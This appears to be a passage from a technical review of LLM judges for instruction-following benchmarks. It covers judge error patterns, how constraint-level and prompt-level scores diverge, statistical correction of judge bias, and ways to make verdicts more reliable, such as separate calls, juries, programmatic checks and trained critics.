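Peng and colleagues read the errors of the leading judges and found two main kinds. In one, the judge accepted partial evidence as full compliance. In a simplified example, a coding assistant had a hidden rule never to reveal secret keys and never to mention the rule. When a user asked for a key, the assistant refused, but explained that a strict rule prevented it from sharing secrets. Under the rubric, the judge had to check whether the assistant had avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The judge answered yes because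 the assistant had protected the key, although it had disclosed the rule.

The other kind of error was adding a requirement that was not in the rubric, such as a particular wording. GPT-5.4 often did this with coding sessions, treating optional steps as compulsory, but it was more lenient with research reports. Claude Opus 4.7 showed the reverse pattern. The prompt can also affect how strict a judge is. On a subset of the coding cases, telling six judges to accept only explicit and complete compliance changed their balanced accuracy by between −9.2 and +11.8 points.

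The leading judges have similar scores but make different mistakes. Among Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, the average overlap between their sets of errors was 16.1% for research reports and 20.6% for coding sessions. Most errors therefore come from the tendencies of individual judges, and relatively few from rubrics that are difficult for all three.

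## How single verdicts become a benchmark score

Each verdict covers one constraint in one response, and researchers combine thousands of verdicts into a published score. The method they use can change which model ranks higher, and it affects how much a judge's mistakes shift the score.

### Counting constraints or counting prompts

Suppose a benchmark has $m$ prompts, and prompt $i$ has $n_i$ constraints. Let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if the response to prompt $i$ meets constraint $j$, and 0 if it doesn't. The constraint-level score is

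$$\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} s_{ij}}{\sum_{i} n_i}$$

Qin and colleagues use this score for InFoBench and call it the decomposed requirements following ratio (DRFR). The prompt-level score is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{n_i} s_{ij}$$

One broken constraint makes the product 0, so a response that meets nine constraints out of ten earns nothing.

The same verdicts can produce different constraint-level scores. If a model meets both constraints in one prompt and four of eight in another, pooling all the constraints gives 6/10, or 60%. Some researchers instead calculate the share for each prompt and then average the shares, which gives 75%. Pooling gives more weight to prompts with more constraints.

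This weighting can help to reverse a ranking. Vasileva tested 15 models on prompts with 1 to 12 constraints and pooled the verdicts. Two of the models, in per cent:

| Model | Constraint-level, all prompts | Prompt-level, all prompts | Constraint-level, one constraint | Constraint-level, twelve constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.1 | 39.4 | 90.5 | 17.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.6 | 24.1 | 78.1 | 42.4 |

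Gemini 3.1 Pro met more constraints in prompts with up to three constraints, and Flash-Lite met more in prompts with four or more. In the pooled score, a prompt with twelve constraints counts twelve times as much as a prompt with one, which favours Flash-Lite. In the prompt-level score, every prompt counts once and models succeed mostly on prompts with few constraints, which favours Gemini 3.1 Pro. Vasileva attributes such differences to how strongly each model's failures are correlated. That probably matters too, because a model whose broken constraints are concentrated in a few responses fails fewer prompts.

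Some constraints only make sense if the response has met another one. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, describe how the benchmark ComplexBench handles this: if a response fails a prerequisite, it automatically fails every constraint that depends on it. If $D(j)$ is the set of constraints on which constraint $j$ depends, its adjusted verdict is

$$s'_{j} = s_{j}\prod_{k \in D(j)} s_{k}$$

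Under this rule, the response "R-rated" from MCJudgeBench, which left out the required explanation, would also fail on the explanation's length and tone, whatever the judge said about them. The rule makes the scoring consistent, but it also counts one omission several times. The prompt-level score would be 0 with or without the rule. If the judge wrongly answers "no" on a prerequisite, everything that depends on it fails too.

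When prompts are very long, the prompt-level score stops being informative. *EIFBENCH* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has 1,000 prompts, each with about eight tasks and 74 constraints. On the 450 prompts based on two-person dialogues, the best models met every constraint in two prompts (0.44%), GPT-4o did so in one, and all the other models did so in none.

Zou and colleagues therefore also score each task separately. Their printed formula for a task with $c$ constraints is

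$$\frac{1}{c}\prod_{k=1}^{c} S_k$$

where $S_k$ is the verdict on constraint $k$. This looks like a misprint. With about nine constraints per task, a perfect response would score only about 0.11, yet the published results go up to 0.35. The reward that the researchers use for training has the product without the division, and the benchmark scores presumably do too. On that reading, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, fully satisfied about 35% of tasks in the dialogue prompts while meeting 79% of constraints.

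### Why prompt-level scores fall so quickly

If a model meets each constraint with probability $p$, and success on one constraint is independent of success on the others, it meets all $n$ constraints with probability

$$p \times p \times \dots \times p = p^{n}$$

A model that meets 95% of constraints would therefore satisfy only 60% of prompts with ten constraints:

| Constraint-level score | 5 constraints | 10 constraints | 20 constraints |
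|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

Prompt-level scoring magnifies small differences between good models. When a model satisfies 97% of constraints instead of 95%, its prompt-level score on prompts with ten constraints rises from 60% to 74%.

To see whether real models behave like this, researchers need prompts that differ only in the number of constraints. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, built such a benchmark, ManyIFEval. They took 216 requests from IFEval and gave each one between one and ten compatible constraints, which programs then checked. These are the results for GPT-4o, with the prediction calculated from the constraint-level score in the same row:

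| Constraints | Constraint-level score | Predicted prompt-level score | Measured prompt-level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| 3 | 90% | 73% | 73% |
| 5 | 89% | 56% | 57% |
| 10 | 85% | 20% | 21% |

The predictions are close, but only if $p$ is measured in prompts with the same number of constraints. GPT-4o met 94% of constraints that came alone, which would predict that it meets all ten constraints in a prompt $0.94^{10}$, or 54%, of the time. The measured rate was 21%. Adding constraints gives the model more chances to fail and also makes each constraint harder to meet.

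Harada and colleagues compared the two ways of measuring $p$ across six models, using a separate success rate for each type of constraint. When they multiplied rates measured on prompts with one constraint, their predictions for prompts with ten were off by 34 points on average. The average error was 2 points when the rates came from prompts with ten constraints.

Models that score alike on a benchmark with few constraints per prompt can differ widely when prompts have more. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B all scored between 84 and 87 on IFEval, where no prompt has more than three constraints. On prompts with ten constraints, GPT-4o satisfied all ten 21% of the time, DeepSeek-V3 19% and Qwen2.5-72B only 2%. Extrapolating from prompts with fewer constraints only partly solves this problem. Harada and colleagues fitted a statistical model to prompts with up to five constraints, and its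 predictions for ten constraints were off by 15 points on average. The error fell to 3 points when they included prompts with up to nine.

Vasileva found an even steeper collapse in August 2026, with newer models but harder constraints, such as sentences that each have more words than the one before. Averaged over the 15 models, the constraint-level score for $k$ constraints closely followed

$$72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

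so each extra constraint cost about 8% of the remaining success rate. With eight constraints, models met 40.7% of them but satisfied only 5.7% of prompts. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, fell below half of prompts at seven constraints, and 12 of the 15 models fell below half at three or fewer.

### Where independence fails

Vasileva's average figures don't fit the simple rule, because $0.407^8$ is about 0.08%, not 5.7%. Much of the discrepancy comes from averaging over very different models. With eight constraints, GPT-5.5 met 80% and DeepSeek V4 Pro met 12%, and the strong models account for most of the full successes. Raising each model's rate to the eighth power before averaging gives about 1.5%, which is much closer but still too low.

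Part of the remainder comes from failures that occur together. Vasileva measured this with the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes that is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide. The average over 601 pairs of constraints was 0.067, so most pairs were close to independent. The exceptions were pairs that depend on the same feature of the response. For example, phi was 0.50 between a required number of sentences and an acrostic, in which the first letters of the sentences spell a word. A response with the wrong number of sentences will usually fail both.

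Refusals have a similar effect, because a model that declines to answer breaks nearly every constraint at once. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the satisfiable prompts they failed. Prompts also vary in difficulty, so full successes are concentrated among the easier ones. Both patterns raise the prompt-level score above $p^n$. GPT-5.5 met 85.8% of constraints in prompts with six, so $p^n$ is about 40%, but it met all six in at least half of those prompts.

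Conflicts between constraints, by contrast, lower the score. Vasileva's program rejected combinations that no response could satisfy, which made up about 98% of those it drew with 12 constraints. Anand and Chattaraj drew up to 20 constraints at random from a pool of 22 and did not screen the combinations, arguing that real prompts aren't screened either. The constraint-level score was about 96% with one constraint. With 20, it fell to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% for GPT-5-mini.

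Many of those prompts were impossible to satisfy in full. One constraint asks for valid JSON, which rules out nine of the others, including headings in markdown (a simple notation for formatting text). A random set of 20 constraints includes the JSON one about 91% of the time, along with at least seven of the nine it rules out. Even a perfect model could therefore score at most about 9% on average at the prompt level on sets of this size. In one prompt with eight constraints, GPT-5-mini produced valid JSON, which broke four other constraints, including a summary line and a title of at most ten words.

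Anand and Chattaraj also tested every pair of constraints for independence by calculating

$$P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A)\,P(B)$$

which is 0 if constraints $A$ and $B$ are independent and negative if they get in each other's way. Of the 231 pairs, 15 were logically impossible. Among the rest, the researchers report that about 12% failed together significantly more often than the single rates predicted. They also give a 95% confidence interval of 4.6% to 11.6%, which doesn't contain 12%, so the exact share is doubtful. Some conflicts are plain enough, though. The model never managed exactly five bullet points together with a section on assumptions, although a response can easily have both.

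The simple rule also assumes that all constraints are equally hard. Harada and colleagues in effect tested this assumption with a second benchmark, StyleMBPP, which adds up to six style rules to short programming problems. When given all six rules, GPT-4o met 94% of them, and its prompt-level score of 68% is almost exactly what $0.94^6$ predicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet met 80% of the rules, which predicts a score of 26%, but it met all six in only 1% of prompts. It kept lines within 79 characters in only 2% of responses when all six rules applied, compared with 97% when that was the only rule.

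A single rule that nearly always fails caps the prompt-level score, however well the model follows the rest. The product of n unequal rates is always smaller than their average raised to the nth power. The model here has one specific fault, which an automatic code formatter could largely repair. A reader could wrongly conclude from the prompt-level score alone that the model can't follow style rules, or from the constraint-level score alone that it is moderately careless.

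### What a judge's errors do to the scores

Most of the scores so far are based on verdicts from programs with low error rates. An LLM judge makes more errors, which can be measured by its sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of met constraints that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of broken constraints that it rejects.

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60. These values are plausible for a good judge, given that Gemini 3 Pro missed about a third of the broken constraints in IF-RewardBench. The judge assesses 1,000 constraints for each of two models:

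| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints met | 800 | 900 |
| Met constraints that the judge accepts | 760 | 855 |
| Constraints broken | 200 | 100 |
| Broken constraints that the judge accepts | 80 | 40 |
| True constraint-level score | 80% | 90% |
| Observed constraint-level score | 84% | 89.5% |

The true gap of 10 points shrinks to 5.5. If $\theta$ is the true rate, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity, the observed rate is

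$$o = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

The judge raises A's score and slightly lowers B's. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the point at which the error changes direction:

$$\theta = \frac{1-q_0}{(1-q_0)+(1-q_1)}$$

For this judge, the observed score matches the true score when the true score is 0.40/0.45, or 89%. Below that, the judge wrongly accepts more constraints than it wrongly rejects, so the observed score is too high. Above it, the observed score is too low, so even a lenient judge can underrate an excellent model.

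The errors compound at the prompt level. If each prompt has five constraints, and both the constraints and the judge's errors are independent, the true prompt-level scores are $0.80^5$, or 33%, for A and $0.90^5$, or 59%, for B. The judge would report $0.84^5$, or 42%, and $0.895^5$, or 57%, which shrinks the gap from 26 points to about 16. The judge passes 42% of A's responses, but only $(0.80 \times 0.95)^5$, or 25%, of A's responses meet all five constraints and get five correct verdicts. About two in five of A's passing responses have therefore broken at least one constraint.

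With long lists, wrong rejections become the larger problem. The judge would accept all ten constraints for only 60% of perfect responses, because $0.95^{10}$ is 0.60. An average EIFBENCH prompt has 74 constraints, and the judge would accept all of them for about 2% of perfect responses. Zou and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge, so the near-zero scores for meeting every constraint may partly reflect GPT-4o's errors.

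Harada and colleagues measured the distortion directly by scoring ManyIFEval both with programs and with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Constraints | Prompt-level score from programs | Prompt-level score from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.4% | 81.5% |
| 10 | 21.3% | 65.7% |

The judge's scores were much too high and showed less than half of the decline. The program scores match those for GPT-4o's own responses, so the model was apparently judging itself. If its verdicts were independent, it must have accepted about 96% of constraints in both rows, since $0.96^5$ is about 0.815 and $0.96^{10}$ about 0.66. The share of constraints actually met fell from 89% to 85%. The share of broken constraints therefore rose by about a third while the judge's acceptance rate barely changed, which means it caught very few of them.

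### Correcting the observed score

If the judge's error rates are known, the true rate can be recovered. Grouping the terms that contain $\theta$ gives

$$o = \theta(q_1 + q_0 - 1) + (1 - q_0)$$

and solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{o + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}$$

For model A this is $(0.84 + 0.60 - 1)/(0.95 + 0.60 - 1)$, or $0.44/0.55$, which recovers 80%. The same calculation gives 90% for model B. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for LLM judges.

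The denominator is called Youden's $J$. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts broken constraints as often as met ones. The judge's errors multiply every true difference by $J$. The correction divides by $J$, which restores the difference but also magnifies random noise by $1/J$.

In practice, researchers estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, which is a sample of constraints that people have also labelled. Suppose the set has $m_1$ met and $m_0$ broken constraints, and the judge then assesses $n$ further constraints. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give the variance of the corrected score as approximately

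$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{o(1-o)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

The terms in the brackets account for the limited test set, the uncertain specificity and the uncertain sensitivity. With 1,000 verdicts on model A and 100 labelled constraints of each kind, the 95% confidence interval is about 80% ± 8 points. The uncorrected interval is narrower, at 84% ± 2 points, but excludes the true value. In a simulation by Lee, Zeng and colleagues with a slightly different judge, uncorrected intervals almost never contained the true rate, while corrected ones did about 95% of the time.

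The same researchers tested the correction on real human preferences between chatbot responses, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. It brought the bias in six models' win rates close to zero, and the intervals contained the true win rates in 95% to 99% of trials. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

Human labels alone can give a more precise estimate than correcting the judge's verdicts. If people labelled 200 of model A's constraints and the researchers ignored the judge, the interval would be 80% ± 6 points, narrower than the corrected interval, which needs just as many labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues calculated that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity helps only if both are at least about 85%, and even then only when the true rate is near the middle of the range. None of the seven judges they tested on the chatbot preferences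 was good enough, although GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

The correction is more attractive if one calibration set can serve many models. Errors in the estimated sensitivity and specificity then affect all the models alike and partly cancel in a comparison. With the numbers above, the corrected gap between A and B would be 10 ± 6 points, so the data would show that B is better.

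These formulas treat verdicts as independent, but verdicts on the same response often aren't, which makes the intervals too narrow. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in its use of a classifier (sensitivity 0.871, specificity 0.968) to decide which of 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. To get an interval, the study resampled whole papers 10,000 times, keeping each paper's pairs together, and also varied the classifier's two error rates. For instruction following, the equivalent is to resample whole prompts.

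Researchers can't get a prompt-level score by correcting the constraint-level score and raising it to the power $n$ unless failures are independent. They could instead apply the formula to whole prompts, counting a prompt as accepted if the judge accepts every constraint. In the example with five constraints, the judge would then catch 76% of A's failed prompts but only 71% of B's, because B's failed responses tend to break fewer constraints. Correcting B's score with A's error rates would give 62% instead of 59%. This small error arises even though the judge treats individual constraints from both models the same way.

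### When error rates differ between models

The problem is much worse if the judge is better at catching one model's mistakes than another's. Suppose researchers calibrate the judge on model A and then assess model C, which meets 75% of constraints but breaks the others in less obvious ways, so that the judge's specificity for C is only 0.40. The observed rate for C is $0.75 \times 0.95 + 0.25 \times 0.60$, or 86%, and correcting it with A's error rates gives 84%. The uncorrected scores put C about 2 points ahead of A, and the correction widens that lead to 4 points, although C is actually 5 points worse.

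Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this with real models. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions from MMLU-Pro. The verdicts concern right and wrong answers, not constraints, but the arithmetic is the same. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points:

| Subject and judge | True lead | Uncorrected | Corrected with shared error rates | PPI++ |
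|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it 22 to 33 points behind, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. The judges were much worse at grading Gemma. With Mistral Large as the judge, $J$ was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points, because dividing by a $J$ close to zero magnifies small errors.

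PPI++, a refinement of a method called prediction-powered inference, copes better with a weak judge. It starts from the human labels for the model under test and adjusts them with the judge's scores:

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda\,(o_{\text{test}} - o_{\text{cal}})$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the share of calibration items that people marked correct, and $o_{\text{test}}$ and $o_{\text{cal}}$ are the shares of the test and calibration sets that the judge accepts. The weight $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero as the judge gets worse, so a useless judge leaves the human result almost unchanged. However, every new model needs its own human labels. Even PPI++ overstated Gemma's lead in biology by about 9 to 10 points, and most of its intervals missed the true value.

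On instruction-following benchmarks, a judge's error rate probably differs from model to model. Wen and colleagues found that judging gets harder when stronger models write the responses, so a judge calibrated on a weak model will probably miss more of a strong model's failures than expected. Judges also assess some types of constraint more accurately than others, and two models can break different types.

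Fiedler recommends publishing each model's sensitivity, specificity and $J$, and the difference in $J$ between models with its confidence interval. In biology this check would have given a clear warning. In maths the interval included zero with both judges, so the check gave no warning. But the shared correction still showed Qwen clearly ahead when the two models were practically level.

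## Ways to make the verdicts more reliable

Correcting a score for known error rates fixes the average but not the individual wrong verdicts. To get fewer wrong verdicts, researchers have changed how they prompt the judge, combined several verdicts, used programs for part of the work, and trained judges on checked or human-labelled examples.

### One rubric per call, with reasons first

A judge can answer all the rubrics for a response in one call or each in a call of its own, and it can give its verdict at once or write its reasons first. Pan and colleagues tried all four combinations on a sample of the disputed cases in RubricEval. Balanced accuracy, in per cent, was:

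| Rubrics per call | Reasons first | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | no | 63.4 | 61.0 |
| All | yes | 70.4 | 69.9 |
| One | no | 75.5 | 69.0 |
| One | yes | 82.2 | 77.4 |

Pan and colleagues suggest that a judge with many rubrics to answer overlooks some of them, and that writing reasons makes the judge look for evidence.

GPT-4.1's gain of 18.8 points is probably too large. The cases were selected because four judges, including GPT-4.1, disagreed on them when answering all the rubrics at once. GPT-4.1 also helped to label the easy cases, answering one rubric per call and giving reasons, so the test partly compared it with its own earlier answers. Qwen2.5-32B did not help select the cases, so its gain of 16.4 points is better evidence, although the same procedure produced the labels.

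Tests with other labels support separate calls less clearly. *IF-CRITIC* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight general models on 5,335 constraints, most labelled by people and the rest by programs, and averaged each model's F1 scores for met and broken constraints. When given one constraint per call instead of the whole checklist, GPT-4.1 rose from 0.771 to 0.794, and the three other models that don't reason at length gained about as much. But three of the four reasoning models did worse (o4-mini fell from 0.849 to 0.832), and Gemini 3 Pro barely changed. The researchers think that long reasoning lets a judge use the whole checklist to see how the constraints relate to each other. Separate calls therefore seem worth trying for judges that don't reason at length, but may not help those that do.

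There is stronger evidence that reasoning itself makes judges more reliable. When Wen and colleagues switched off GLM-4.6's reasoning on IF-RewardBench, its ranking correlation with human verdicts fell from 0.422 to 0.284, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 0.285 to 0.253. GPT-4 did worse with reasoning on LLMBar's misleading pairs, but there it judged whole responses without a checklist to keep it focused on the constraints.

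Judging each criterion in a separate call raises the cost by less than the number of calls suggests. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran the same judges with one criterion per call and with all criteria in one call. Separate calls cost about 1.8 times as much for GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The judge has to process the response again in each call, but it writes an explanation for every criterion either way.

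### How much the choice of judge changes a score

Pan and colleagues also gave three judges the same responses, which Qwen2.5-7B had written for the benchmark CF-Bench. When the judges answered all the rubrics at once without giving reasons, the constraint-level score was 55% with GPT-5.1 as the judge and 80% with GPT-4o. When they answered one rubric per call and gave their reasons first, the three scores ranged from 62% to 74%.

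A gap of 25 points is much larger than the differences that benchmarks are supposed to measure. In the *IF-CRITIC* experiments, which used GPT-4o as the judge for CF-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B scored 79% and Qwen2.5-32B scored 84%. Changing the judge can therefore shift a score five times as much as switching to a model more than four times the size. Even the remaining 12 points would be more than twice the difference between the two models.

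Nobody labelled the CF-Bench responses by hand for this comparison, so the narrower range shows that the judges agreed more, but not that they were right more often. But GPT-4o did poorly on RubricEval's hard cases, which makes its 80% the least believable of these scores.

### Asking the same judge several times

Researchers can also run one judge several times and take the majority verdict as final. If each run is right with probability $p$, and the runs are independent, the majority of an odd number $n$ of runs is right with probability

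$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}$$

For $p = 0.8$, this gives 90% with three runs and 94% with five, and it approaches 100% as runs are added. Real judges improve much less. On IF-RewardBench, Wen and colleagues measured these ranking correlations:

| Runs | GLM-4.6 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.422 | 0.285 |
| 3 | 0.460 | 0.298 |
| 5 | 0.484 | 0.296 |
| 7 | 0.484 | 0.298 |
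| 9 | 0.480 | 0.294 |

Running GLM-4.6 five times raised its score by 0.062 at about five times the cost, and further runs added nothing. A single run of Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.609.

Majority voting over repeated runs eventually stops helping because only part of a judge's error is random. Suppose a judge checks 100 constraints. On 70 it is right every time, on 20 its verdict varies between runs and is right 75% of the time, and on the last 10 it misreads the requirement and is right only 10% of the time. On average, one run gets 86 verdicts right, a majority of five gets 88, and a majority of nine gets 89. More runs can't raise the average above 90, because they make the majority verdict on the last 10 constraints more likely to be wrong.

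### Juries of different judges

A jury of judges from different companies might remove errors that repeated runs of one judge cannot, because the judges might misread different requirements. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this with a jury of Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on nine human-labelled datasets, including learners' essays, dialogues, chemistry answers and health advice. The judges worked from written criteria, much as they would when scoring instruction following, although none of the datasets tests instruction following itself.

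The researchers first checked whether judges make the same mistakes. They took the 84 most confident errors that Jev, a decision model, made on the seven sets that mostly use graded scales, and counted how often the three LLM judges gave the same wrong answer. To estimate how often this would happen if the errors were independent, they used each judge's rate of giving that answer to other items with the same criterion and human label. By this estimate, the judges would have repeated Jev's error in about 127 of 252 verdicts, but they repeated it in 242.

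Some of these "errors" may be defensible, since the human raters disagreed on most of them. That is less likely for HealthBench, a set of yes-or-no criteria for medical chatbots, because physicians were unanimous on 11 of the 12 errors sampled. The LLM judges repeated Jev's answer in 32 of 36 verdicts on those 12 errors, against 10 expected. Over all 92 of Jev's errors on HealthBench, including the less confident ones, they repeated 56%, against 28% expected.

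Shared errors put a floor under what a jury can achieve. Let $s$ be the share of verdicts that every judge gets wrong together, and let $u$ be the chance that a judge independently errs on any of the others. One judge's error rate is $s + (1-s)u$, and the error rate of a three-judge majority is

$$s + (1-s)(3u^2 - 2u^3)$$

If each judge is wrong 20% of the time and no errors are shared, the jury is wrong 10.4% of the time. If half of each judge's errors are shared ($s$ = 10%), the jury is wrong 13.1% of the time, and adding judges cannot bring this below 10%.

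In the experiment, the jury tied with the most accurate comparable judge on one of the nine sets and trailed it by 0.2 to 12.8 points on the other eight. The comparison somewhat favours the single judge, because the researchers identified it from the same results, and a user choosing in advance could pick the wrong one. On HealthBench the jury was right about 77% of the time, while its members scored 70%, 76% and 80%. A jury is a reasonable hedge for someone who can't tell which judge is best, but testing the judges on a labelled sample is probably a better use of the money.

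Juries may do better when their members are equally strong and fail on different cases, as the leading judges in RuVerBench mostly did.

Agreement between judges can also help decide which verdicts people should check. Pan and colleagues had people label 506 verdicts on which judges had tended to disagree. When four judges gave the same verdict on these cases, they were right 96.6% of the time. When they split, the majority was right only 69.5% of the time, well below o3's 79.9%. Human labels are therefore most useful on split verdicts, although a sample of only split verdicts can't show how often a judge errs overall.

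A cascade saves money by having a cheap judge assess every case and pass only its least certain verdicts to an expensive judge. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated such cascades using recorded verdicts. On HealthBench, Jev backed by Gemini came within half a point of Gemini's accuracy for about 16% of the cost. Cascades were rarely more accurate than the expensive judge alone. They can beat it only when the cheap judge keeps a correct verdict that the expensive judge would have gotten wrong, which seldom happens if the two judges make mistakes on the same cases.

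### Programs for counting, judges for the rest

Having a program check whatever can be counted avoids many of the errors that a judge repeats and that other judges also make. ComplexBench does this by combining rules with GPT-4, as Goldstein and colleagues describe. Their own benchmark, LIFT-Bench, has 784 tasks in which a model drafts a document, usually from an outline. Programs check the language, letter case, emoji and keyword counts. Gemma-4-31B judges the required content, tables, lists and code examples on a scale from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counts as a pass.

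Each constraint in an outlined task belongs to one section, and the judge sees only the text to which the constraint applies. It also gets a short substitute for the original prompt, which names the document's topic and the section but none of the other constraints. On the 305 pairs of a requirement and a response that people had labelled, this changed the verdicts as follows:

| Judge | Text shown | Valid pairs accepted (of 227) | Invalid pairs rejected (of 78) | Macro-F1 |
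|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | whole document | 224 | 10 | 0.541 |
| Gemma-4-31B | relevant part | 221 | 33 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | whole document | 205 | 4 | 0.444 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | relevant part | 131 | 49 | 0.558 |

Gemma improved with little downside when given only the relevant parts. It rejected 23 more invalid pairs and only three more valid ones, with less text to process. It still accepted 45 of the 78 invalid pairs, so trouble finding the right passage was only part of its problem. Qwen went from accepting almost every pair to rejecting 96 valid ones, and its accuracy fell from 69% to 59% even though its macro-F1 rose. The sample exaggerates Qwen's strictness because Goldstein and colleagues balanced it using Qwen's own verdicts on the relevant parts.

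The method requires knowing which passage each constraint governs. LIFT-Bench's outlines provide this information, but ordinary instructions rarely come with an outline, and some constraints, such as one on the tone of a letter, apply to the whole text. Where the passage is easy to recognise, a language model can find it and a program can do the counting. Wen and colleagues did this when preparing training data for IF-CRITIC. For a constraint such as "each title must be 8 characters long", one model extracted the titles, a script measured them, and another model revised its verdict using the measurements. Leaving this step out lowered the trained judge's average F1 by 0.034 to 0.070 on the four test sets.

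Combining programs and judges also helps when the verdicts are used as training rewards. Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, a published training set where the reward depends only on constraints a program can check, and separately on their own LIFT-Train, where most of the reward depends on content scored by a judge. By step 180, the IFTrain model's median response had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5, and 28.5% of its responses earned a high reward with fewer than 30 words, while none of the LIFT-Train model's responses did.

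LIFT-Train's prompts ask for whole documents, which makes very short responses unlikely in any case. But a version without outlines, closer to IFTrain's prompts, also avoided the collapse. The benefit elsewhere was small. On AdvancedIF, the LIFT-Train model gained 0.9 points and the IFTrain model lost 1.8.

### Critics trained for the job

Wen and colleagues trained IF-CRITIC, a 14-billion-parameter model, only to check constraints. A companion model first turns the instruction into a checklist, and IF-CRITIC then gives a reason and a verdict for every item in a single call.

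The judge's training data came from DeepSeek-R1, which wrote five critiques of each of about 110,000 responses. Two other models checked the critiques, and scripts corrected the verdicts on length. The researchers kept a verdict only if at least 75% of the remaining critiques agreed on it. Repeated sampling thus happened only during training, not every time someone uses the judge. People who inspected 353 of these verdicts found 96% of them correct.

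In a second stage, the model learned from pairs of critiques that differed only where one contained a wrong verdict. This focused the training on the mistakes rather than on unrelated differences in wording.

| Judge | F1, average of four sets | Broken constraints: EvalCritic | CF-Bench | TRACE | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF-CRITIC | 0.866 | 0.806 | 0.785 | 0.739 | 0.844 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, separate calls | 0.857 | 0.744 | 0.794 | 0.704 | 0.898 |
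| o4-mini, one call | 0.849 | 0.753 | 0.761 | 0.639 | 0.900 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, separate calls | 0.668 | 0.362 | 0.459 | 0.374 | 0.590 |

Training clearly works, since IF-CRITIC is far better than a general model from the same family with five times as many parameters. Its lead over Gemini 3 Pro is less secure because it depends on EvalCritic, the researchers' own test set. On the other three sets, Gemini's average is slightly higher, at 0.871 against 0.865. Compared with the two leading general models, IF-CRITIC does worst on Multi-IF, where programs can check every constraint without a language model.

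When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning, each step took about three times as long with verdicts from the reasoning model QwQ-32B as with verdicts from IF-CRITIC. IF-CRITIC's verdicts also improved the model more, raising its score on the first turn of Multi-IF from 76.1% to 81.9%, compared with 78.6% for QwQ-32B's. Programs scored that test, so the gain doesn't depend on another LLM judge.

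### Rubrics and labels from people

A judge can apply a rubric perfectly and still give a useless verdict if the rubric misstates what the user wanted. For *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) had the person who wrote each prompt also write its rubrics, so that both would reflect the same intention. Other people then reviewed the rubrics in several rounds.

The researchers also trained a model to write rubrics and compared its lists with those of experts on new prompts. Training raised F1 from 0.639 to 0.790. If precision and recall were equal, the trained model still missed about a fifth of the experts' criteria. By contrast, people who inspected the constraints written by IF-CRITIC's checklist generator judged 99.3% of them correct. The two tests measure different things, since a list can be correct without matching an expert's. Automatic rubrics are probably adequate when an instruction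 spells out its constraints, and riskier when the constraints depend on earlier conversation or on what the user left unsaid.

Even with good rubrics, reliable verdicts require a good judge. He and colleagues collected human verdicts, with reasons, on responses to a separate set of prompts. They first trained Llama 4 Maverick to imitate these verdicts and reasons, then rewarded it for each verdict that matched the human one. Its F1 against human labels rose from 0.515 to 0.656 after the first stage and 0.728 after the second. OpenAI's o3-mini, which the researchers use to score AdvancedIF, reached 0.723.

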